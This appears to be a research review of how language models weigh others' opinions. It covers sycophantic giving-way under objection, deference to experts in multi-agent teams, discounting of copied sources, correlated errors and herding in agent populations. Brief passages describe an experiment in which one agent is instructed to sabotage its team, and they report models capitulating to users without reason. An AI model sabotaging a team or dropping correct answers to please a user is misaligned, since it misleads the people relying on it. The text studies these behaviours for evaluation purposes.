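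This doesn't mean base models already defer to expertise in the right way. None of the ten pairs contrasts a belief with a wish, and several concern only how forcefully someone speaks. Base models also didn't clearly discount the unreliable stranger. That discount appeared only after further training and was usually small, although it reached about four log-odds units in Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 billion parameters or more.

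According to Yao and colleagues, a well-trained model would keep a firm answer when someone objects without a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and give way less readily the firmer its answer was. Each of the 13 versions they tested failed to do at least one of these, but each behavior appeared in at least one version. For example, when the user named another answer in conversation, Qwen2.5's chat version almost always gave up its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

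Each of the tests described so far covers only some of the controls.

| Control | *BASIL* | Botas and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Yang and Yeung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence without anyone's opinion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claims on both sides | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Useless or unreliable source | No | No | Yes, in words | Yes, with a number |
| Independent and copied opinions | No | No | No | No |
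| Bare mention | No | No | Yes | No |
| Change of audience | No | No | No | No |

Shao et al. and Shapira et al. supply the two controls missing from all four. An experimenter could combine them all, but the results would still depend on three assumptions about the model.

### Does stated confidence measure belief?

A model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it answers. *BASIL* avoids this problem by treating stated probabilities as behaviour, which is enough to show that a model's outputs are inconsistent. But those probabilities can depend on how the researcher asks for them. Llama 3.2 1B moved towards the user's view by 1.16 log-odds units when asked for a percentage, but away from it by 0.80 when asked how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome. The two prompts also worded the user's opinion differently, so the answer format may not explain the whole reversal.

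A test can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the options instead of asking it for a number, but these probabilities can also be badly calibrated. The finished chat models in Yao and colleagues' test typically assigned at least 89% probability to their chosen answer, although they were right on only 57% to 71% of the MMLU questions. Suppose a model assigns 95% to an answer but is right only 60% of the time when it is that confident. If a single peer who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer according to its own confidence but switch according to its actual accuracy. Test designers therefore have to specify whether they are checking that a model is consistent with its own confidence or that it reaches the right answer.

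A correct probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, a distinction that *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) explores. Someone who has seen three heads in four coin tosses and someone who has seen 750 in 1,000 might both expect heads 75% of the time. After one more tail, simple counting lowers the first estimate to 60% but leaves the second at almost 75%.

### Do models believe the accuracy they are given?

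The same distinction applies to the peers' accuracy. Suppose the model treats 70% as the average of two equally likely cases, one in which all three peers are right 50% of the time and one in which all three are right 90% of the time. Their unanimous answer then multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 6.8 instead of 12.7, and the model should assign its own answer a probability of 37% instead of 24%. An experimenter who treated 70% as the peers' exact accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had underweighted its peers.

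Small models seem to make little use of stated accuracy rates. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) attributed hints about multiple-choice answers to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. A friend's hint moved three small models hardly more than the dog's did. The researchers also told two of these models how often the source was right. Both still moved substantially towards the hinted answer when the stated rate was 25%, which is chance with four options, and when it was 0%, which makes the hint evidence against that answer.

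The models moved away from an option when the hint said it was not the answer, so they could use negative information when it was explicit. Warnings not to trust the source weakened its influence but did not remove it. The remaining influence looks like the constant a in the scoring formula, which represents a pull towards any suggested answer.

Guo and colleagues also show how training could produce such a pull. They rewarded a small artificial network equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative source more.

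Larger models can use stated accuracies well, as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did with the six reports. When a model is told that its peers are right 70% of the time but updates as though they were right 90% of the time, asking it how often it expects them to be right could help explain why. If it answers 70%, it is probably weighing the evidence wrongly, and if it answers 90%, it probably didn't accept the stated figure.

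### Do models recognise the test?

A prompt that gives three peers' exact accuracy looks like an exam question, and a model may treat it as one. Its answer would then show that it can do the calculation, but not how it would respond to three colleagues in an ordinary email thread. The audience control has a similar problem, because a model told that a grader will read its answer can tell it is being tested.

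Botas and colleagues reduced this risk by having their prompt writers imitate ordinary requests and never mention an experiment. But ordinary users rarely say how accurate they are or whether they copied one another, so realistic prompts make the right response harder to calculate. The gap between conversation and instructions also shows that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, whether or not the model suspects a test.

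An experimenter could present the same peers, accuracies and answers once as a probability problem and once as messages between colleagues. If the model followed useless peers only in the messages, the probability problem would have underestimated its sycophancy. That result alone wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the problem as a test, because it might use evidence better when the numbers are set out clearly.

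## Whether models recognise who knows best

To benefit from the best-informed member of a group, a model must identify that member and give their answer enough weight. Many models can identify the better source when asked, but barely use that information. There is much less evidence on whether a model can recognise when it is the expert.

### Teams with one expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of four models could match their best member. Each model first answered alone. The team then discussed the question for four rounds, speaking in random order, and chose its answer by majority vote.

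Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the facts known to every member favour the wrong one. The researchers created an expert by giving one model the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. They told some teams nothing about the expert. They told others which member had the most accurate ranking, and instructed them to start from it and avoid "compromising or averaging". The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

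The table shows the average error, which adds up how many places each item is from its correct position.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert barely helped on the two survival tasks. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself was not the problem. Ranking four candidates at random would give an average error of 5, so the teams in Student Body President did worse than chance until they knew who the expert was, and only slightly better afterwards. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

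The researchers also gave teams of four different models, such as GPT-5 alongside the weaker GPT-4o, five standard tests of 100 questions each. The expert could change with each question, because it was a model that had answered that question correctly alone or, if none had, the team's most accurate model overall. A team that always copied its expert would therefore answer every question correctly that at least one member had solved alone.

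| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that were told who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the figures in the last column, and they beat their best single model on four of the five tests. The paper's conclusion gives their shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1%, but those numbers come from the same calculation for teams that were not told.

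Pappu and colleagues also conclude that teams fail mainly at using expertise, not at identifying it. That conclusion fits the survival tasks better than the standard tests, where naming the expert closed 80% of the gap on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500 and 55% on GPQA Diamond, though only 41% on Humanity's Last Exam and none on MMLU-Pro. The last column is also a harsh target for a team that has to find its own expert, because it includes lucky guesses. If four models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but no discussion could reveal which guess was right.

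### Compromise and the protection it gives

To find out why teams wasted expertise, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what members said in discussions where everyone knew who the expert was. In one discussion, the expert gives reasons for not moving a heating unit up the list, and a teammate proposes eighth place as a compromise, which Pappu and colleagues call integrative compromise. Teams that did this more often fell further short of their expert, with correlations of 0.55 in NASA Moon Survival and 0.69 in Student Body President. Teams whose other members more often deferred to the expert did better. The pattern in Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant, and these correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors.

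Averaging a team's estimates can be more accurate than relying on its expert alone, if the expert's estimate gets enough weight. Suppose an expert's estimates have an average squared error of 1, and three less-informed members each have an average squared error of 9, with unrelated errors. The best weighted average gives the expert 75% of the weight and has an error of 0.75. Weighting all four equally gives an error of 1.75, which is worse than using the expert's estimate alone.

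The shortfall also grew with team size across teams of two, four and eight on the ranking tasks. The correlation between size and shortfall was 0.42 to 0.59 when the team knew who the expert was. Weighting all members' views equally can explain this if the less-informed members tend to make the same mistakes.

| Team size, including one expert | Error of a plain average, unrelated mistakes | Error of a plain average, identical mistakes |
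|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

Pappu and colleagues did not measure how similar the members' mistakes were, so this is only a possible explanation. They measured the effect of size only with the two small models, not on the standard tests.

Compromise may also limit the harm a bad member can do. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly suffered. The researchers suggest that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. However, they ran each condition only three times, and the other members had no reason to think the saboteur knew more than they did.

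A harder test would label the saboteur as the expert. An automatically optimised prompt told team members to copy the expert almost without exception. It cut the team's error in NASA Moon Survival from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert alone had an error of 13.6. A team following that prompt would presumably copy a mislabelled saboteur just as closely.

### Is the word "expert" evidence?

The experts named in Pappu and colleagues' study did know more. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested the effect of the expert label when the experts were no more accurate than other groups. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes/no questions about reading passages, general reasoning and morals. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time regardless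 of the label. The table shows how often the models gave the same answer as a group of nine when that answer was wrong.

| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Morals | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Answering alone, the models missed about 11% of the reading questions, so seeing the other language models' answers raised their error rate on those questions by only about 5 points, while seeing the experts' answers raised it by about 25.

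Answers from human friends had about the same effect as answers from other models. In a second experiment, the tested model saw opposite answers from one person and one language model. When it changed its own answer in response, it sided with the person in 81% to 95% of cases if the person was described as an expert, but in only 28% to 40% if the person was described as a friend. No prompt described an expert AI, so the results can't show whether calling an AI an expert would increase its influence as much.

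A label is evidence if people with that label are usually right more often. The labels carried no information in this experiment, but the models couldn't discover that because each prompt stood alone. The sizes of the shifts are also more reasonable than the error rates suggest. On the reading questions, nine experts who were wrong moved Llama's log-odds towards their answer by 7.97, which would be correct if the experts were independent and each right 71% of the time. Nine language models moved them by 3.70, which would be correct if they were independent and each right 60% of the time.

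Llama and the other three language models answered nearly 90% of these questions correctly, well above 60%. But if nine such models share so many errors that they provide only as much evidence as just under two independent ones, a shift of 3.70 is about right. Discounting other models could therefore be sensible, though the experiment doesn't show that Llama did so because of shared errors.

The "expert" label still warrants caution because anyone can write it in a prompt. The reading questions also came with the passage, so the model could check the answer itself.

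Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models treat human and AI advisers differently. The nine models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights, but those prompts stated how accurate the advisers were. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, which gave no accuracy figures, models followed AI majorities more than human ones. Models may rely on whether an adviser is human or AI mainly when they lack a better guide to accuracy.

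### Track records

A track record is stronger evidence than a title. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, where one had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which of the two claims the model supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much more often the model chose a claim when its source had the better record. A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores records scores 0.

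| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the record on its choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Taken at face value, the records favour the better source's claim by 7 to 1, and the sources were otherwise evenly matched. A model that identifies the better record but ignores it therefore fails to use useful evidence.

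Restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. The same additions barely changed the effect in a smaller Qwen model.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a similar gap between how models judge an answer and whether they use it. In a logic task, even after models had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it, they adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

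### Do models discount copies?

A source should count only once when several peers repeat it, even if its record is excellent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule by comparing two speakers who passed on the same observation with two who passed on separate ones. This difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, although the model had almost ignored track records. It changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, but by less than 1 point in another set of scenarios that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence. One result is therefore not enough to conclude that a model understands independence.

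In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used news reports instead of peers. They made up false claims about fictional people, so the models had little but the reports to go on. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
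| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation even when the note explained that they were not. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have overcorrected. It accepted 64% of claims backed by one report but none backed by three reprints once it saw the note, even though three reprints of a story still count as one report.

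The most capable models can adjust correctly when they have all the figures. In the six-report test by Shao and colleagues, the prompt stated how closely the errors in each source's three reports were correlated. The table compares the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth with the number Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

| Correlation between reports | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
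|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct values almost exactly at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake to Haiku, giving the three reports together less weight than a single report.

Real teams rarely have such figures. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that the ability to discount copies depends on what is known about the reports' origins. The text alone reveals nothing about those origins, and even knowing that two reports share a source doesn't show how strongly their errors are related.

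There is very little direct evidence on whether a model discounts peers that are copies of itself. In the closest study, by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority more often when its members supposedly came from their own model family than when they supposedly came from another. Models should instead give peers from one family less weight as a group if those peers tend to make the same mistakes.

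### How often models make the same mistake

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. If both picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed more than 99% of the time. These pairs are extreme, but the study also found that errors were more alike when models were more accurate or shared characteristics such as a developer. Choosing the strongest models for a team may therefore make their agreement less informative than their accuracy suggests.

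When the models tested for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes the gap to correlated errors, but a majority vote can also do worse than the best model because it gives weak models equal weight.

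At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of hidden expertise, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Copies of one model are a more obvious problem. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) warns that several agents running the same model may look like several safeguards but act as one.

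### Does the best-informed member know it?

A well-informed model also has to know when to keep its own answer. Pappu and colleagues found that teams did worse when their named expert accommodated the others more often, with correlations of 0.58 in NASA Moon Survival and 0.61 in Student Body President. These experts had been told in the prompt that their ranking was the most accurate, but at least some of them still gave way. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can recognise its own expertise unaided, because an unnamed expert had no direct way to know that its teammates lacked its special information.

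Pappu and colleagues also let members stay silent when they had nothing to add. If weaker members could recognise their limits, this should have helped teams in which the expert wasn't identified. Compared with ordinary discussion, accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points on three of the five standard tests, stayed the same on one and fell by 3 points on another. With only 100 questions per test, most of these differences could be due to chance.

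Models may also give their own knowledge too little weight once someone suggests another answer. In an arithmetic task, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* estimated that nine models gave their initial log-odds a decision weight of 0.20 to 0.65, when the correct weight is 1. A better-informed model loses far more of its advantage from this underweighting. At a weight of 0.4, a model that initially favoured its answer by 100 to 1 would act as though it favoured it by only about 6 to 1, while a model that was nearly guessing, at 2 to 1, would act as though the odds were 1.3 to 1.

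Teammates could make up for this if each model stated its confidence and the figures were comparable across models. They often aren't, because stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than its accuracy. A team's most confident member may therefore not be its most accurate. Teammates also don't always defer to confidence. Most of the models in Hussain and Nielbo's study were less likely to follow peers who said they were certain.

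Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not give a team of agents all the information it needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compared two tasks in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. In the first, agents had independent readings of a machine's state, and combining their probabilities gave exactly the right result. In the second, agents had to judge whether specifications were compatible. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right.

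When agents share only their confidence, their teammates can miss what the combined evidence shows. For example, one agent might see that a plug is round while another sees that a socket is square. If round and square are equally common, each agent on its own should say there is a 50% chance that they fit. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but teammates need to know the shapes to work out that the plug won't fit.

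## Whether groups of models herd more than groups of people

In the one experiment that allows a comparison, groups of language models herded more than groups of people, although the most capable models came close to the human level. The crowd formed live during the experiment, so a chance early lead could grow into a large majority.

### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran the experiment twice, each time dividing participants among nine separate "worlds". In one world, about 1,400 people chose without any information about others' choices. In each of the other eight, about 700 people saw how many times earlier visitors to that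 world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

In the first run, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, people who could see the counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular, and it made success harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

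There is no correct song to choose, so the standard is what the same kind of people choose in the independent world, where they can't see one another's choices.

### The same experiment with 13 models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned in training which ones were popular, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. Agents then took turns:

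1. The agent sees all 48 titles and picks four.
2. It reads the lyrics of those four songs and decides whether to recommend each one.
3. Each recommendation adds one to the count that the next agent sees.

Each model had 17 worlds. One was independent and had 1,440 agents. The other 16 had 720 agents each and showed the counts beside the titles. Eight of those listed the titles in random order, and the other eight ranked them by count. Across all models, there were 168,480 agents.

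### Measuring a herd

All the measures start from a song's share of the recommendations in its world. Hashemi and colleagues measure divergence from independent judgement as

D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p is the song's share in an influenced world and q is its share in the independent world. D is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose there are only two songs, each with a 50% share in the independent world. If influence raises one of them to 60%, D is 0.02. If it raises the song to 80%, D is 0.19, nearly ten times as large, although the share has moved only three times as far. A ratio between two divergences therefore exaggerates the difference in how far choices moved.

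Unpredictability (U) measures how much the eight influenced worlds differ from one another. For each song, the researchers take the absolute difference between its shares in two worlds and average this over all 28 pairs of worlds. U is the average of these values over the 48 songs. The average overlap between two worlds' shares is easier to picture and equals 1 − 24 × U. An overlap of 100% means that every song had the same share in both worlds, and 0% means that no song was recommended in both.

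The third measure tests whether a herd corrects itself. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and calculate how closely the ranking of songs in each half matches the independent ranking. Self-correction is the change,

Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁,

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rank correlations for the earlier and later halves. A positive value means that later choices moved closer to what the population would have chosen independently.

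### How far the models herded

Divergence across the models averaged about nine times the human level when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the songs were also ranked. The gap narrowed because ranking had a large effect on people. In the ranked worlds, GPT-5 nearly matched people, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

Two independent groups of 720 agents running the same model overlapped by 93% on average. When songs were ranked, two worlds overlapped by only 43%, and by 30% among the eight models that did not reason before answering. Those eight models were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people, which implies that people's worlds overlapped by at least 65%. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people when songs were ranked, but every model was less predictable than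 people when agents saw only the counts.

More capable models herded less. In the ranked worlds, the correlation between divergence and a model's score on a general index of capability was −0.85. With counts alone it was −0.55, which is borderline for ruling out chance with 13 models. The models that reasoned were mostly also the more capable ones, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or capability mattered.

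The next table shows how well each world's final shares correlated with the choices of its first 30 agents or people, and with the choices in the independent world. A correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent choices, counts only | Independent choices, ranked | First 30, counts only | First 30, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
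| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

In the ranked worlds, Gemma 3 4B's later agents almost exactly reproduced the preferences of the first 30 agents, which were only weakly related to what Gemma agents chose independently. The songs that became popular among GPT-5 agents matched GPT-5's independent choices better than the songs that became popular among people matched people's independent choices.

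The low figure of 0.32 for people is partly noise. People downloaded a little over one song each, so the first 30 made only about 35 choices, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

### Did the herds correct themselves?

Human herds usually corrected themselves. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a popular but inferior option can last only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A without any influence, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick it. If later people go halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so the crowd influences the next group less and A's share keeps falling.

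Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab and found that the later half of the downloads matched independent preferences better than the earlier half in 15 of the 16 influenced worlds. Without ranking, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The correction was nearly complete, since random samples of the same size from the independent world reached only 0.79. With ranking, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the random samples.

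One explanation is that the counts became more informative. Early visitors had to choose by name alone and missed many of the best songs. People downloaded only about a third of the songs they listened to, so the counts gradually directed later visitors to songs that others had heard and liked.

The models' worlds did not reliably improve. In the ranked worlds, Δρ averaged close to zero; some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away. This matters more for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5, which had stayed close to its independent choices. Hashemi and colleagues also note that a longer sequence might still have corrected itself.

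### Is the comparison with people fair?

People heard the songs and downloaded them for themselves, while models read lyrics and decided whether to recommend the songs to others. The counts are better evidence of what other people will like than of one's own taste, so the models had more reason to follow them. The models also had to pick exactly four songs to read. People listened to nearly four on average, but at least half listened to no more than one. When Hashemi and colleagues let the models read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence in the ranked worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

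Another difference makes people look more influenced by the counts than they were. People preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models showed little such preference. In the ranked worlds, where popular songs came first, some people therefore chose them only for their position. Results from those worlds may understate how much more the models responded to the counts themselves.

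The model populations were also less varied than the human ones. Each of Hashemi and colleagues' populations was one model playing many personas, and its agents' choices were concentrated on fewer songs than people's even when they saw no counts. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs are equally popular and near 1 when a few take almost all the choices. It averaged 0.45 in the models' independent worlds and 0.19 in people's. A population with more varied tastes is more likely to include someone who ignores the leading song and tries another. A mixed group of models might therefore herd less, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test one.

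They call the human figures a "qualitative benchmark" and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed. Their comparisons between models are more reliable because every model did the same task. The weaker models' higher divergence is also too large to dismiss easily, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that GPT-5 herds slightly more or less than people.

### Choosing between meaningless options

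Models can also settle on one of two options when neither is better. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions, then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, which led to press reports of 1,000 agents reaching a consensus.

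For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option closely followed

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1],

where m is the first option's share minus the second's, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random. If 60% of a group supports an option, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 3 chooses that option 77% of the time, so the majority grows. An agent with β = 0.5 chooses it only 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1. Complete agreement requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

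In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew. The largest group that could agree in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and traced the limit to how well agents perceive a majority. The agents always followed a 75% to 25% majority, whatever the group's size, but had more trouble detecting a slim majority in a long list. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. A model may be able to count a list when asked to, but fail to count it when asked only for an opinion.

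More capable models followed the crowd more in this experiment but less with the songs. This is probably because only the majority distinguished the two options here, while a capable model choosing songs can also use the lyrics and its persona. Following the majority was not a mistake in this experiment, because agents had no private signal to ignore.

The study also provides no comparison with people, because no people did the agents' task. AlphaGalileo's press release about it, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the 1,000 agents with "Dunbar's number", the 150 to 200 people someone can supposedly maintain relationships with. But the agents saw only a stream of simple choices, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

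### When a group settles against its own preference

If agents lean towards one option, their preference and the majority can pull in opposite directions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They added the preference, h, to the formula:

P = ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1].

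The log-odds of choosing the first option are 2βm + 2βh, where 2βm is the pull of the crowd and 2βh is the agent's own leaning.

Agents with β = 2 and h = 0.2 choose the first option 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided. If only 10% of the group supports it, they choose it 8% of the time, so the majority against it grows even though every agent prefers it. With h = 0.4 they would choose it 17% of the time, and the group would recover. This is van de Rijt's condition applied to models.

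In groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents, the starting majority affected the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not others. The groups always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at the start. Evenly divided groups also consistently came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but groups in which 90% started with the second view almost always kept it. Adding 35 agents who never gave up the second view could bring a group round to it, and the group kept that view after they left. More than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed such lasting reversals in Gemma, compared with about 60% in Gemini and 30% in ChatGPT.

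### How group size changes the choice

A group's size can matter even when its agents don't see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met in random pairs and each picked one of two words. Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and remembered only its last five meetings.

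To simulate large groups with little compute, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible sets of remembered meetings, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities. They used four models and 11 pairs of words.

With 24 agents, interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where agents had none. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents from all four models started with nearly the same preferences for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

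Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few chance meetings can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effects average out in a large one, leaving the models' systematic tendencies to decide it. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words.

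A developer who tests a small group may therefore see varied outcomes and miss a bias that would always prevail in a larger one. This result seems to contradict the finding that large groups fail to agree, but the agents in that study had to read a list that grew with the group, whereas Flint and colleagues' agents had the same short memory whatever the group's size. Flint and colleagues' agents also earned points for matching, so agreement was the goal, and only the choice of word could reveal a bias.

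### Agreement without herding

Models that learned from similar data or read the same documents can make the same choice without seeing one another's choices. This is not herding, although researchers sometimes call it that.

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song isolated the effect of shared documents. Trading agents saw the same cryptocurrency prices and could not communicate. As the share of retrieved documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their total holdings became more volatile, but their average profits did not consistently improve. Shared prices alone produced almost no correlation, so the shared documents must account for most of it.

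In an independent world, agents cannot see one another's choices, so any agreement comes from shared training, instructions or sources. Only the additional change when they can see those choices comes from herding. Without this baseline, Hashemi and colleagues could have mistaken the models' concentrated tastes for herding.

Herding and shared misleading evidence also need different remedies. Hiding agents' choices from one another stops herding but doesn't help if they have all read the same misleading document. Giving them different documents reduces that risk, but they can still herd once they see one another's answers.

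### Why the same models can ignore a market

In the trading experiments, models mostly followed their own signals and never herded when herding would have been profitable. Two of those models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed majorities in the experiment with meaningless opinions. The contrast therefore can't come only from testing different models, and several differences between the tasks could explain it.

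The traders had a numerical private signal. Agents choosing between arbitrary opinions had no private signal, and agents choosing songs had only a persona and a list of titles. The public signal was also easier to use in the song experiment, because agents saw a count, while the traders had to interpret a series of trades. In the formula's terms, the traders may have had a strong leaning of their own, faced a weak majority force, or both.

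Popularity also had opposite effects, because purchases usually raise an asset's price, whereas recommendations make a song more prominent and more likely to be read. This difference can't fully explain the results, since the traders still followed their signals when the price stayed fixed.

A weak pull toward the majority can have a large effect when repeated. At β = 1.5, an agent with no preference joins a 51% majority 51.5% of the time, a difference that a test of one agent would hardly detect. In a large group, however, repeated choices would push that majority to about 93%. The trading game had only eight traders, while the song worlds had 720 agents.

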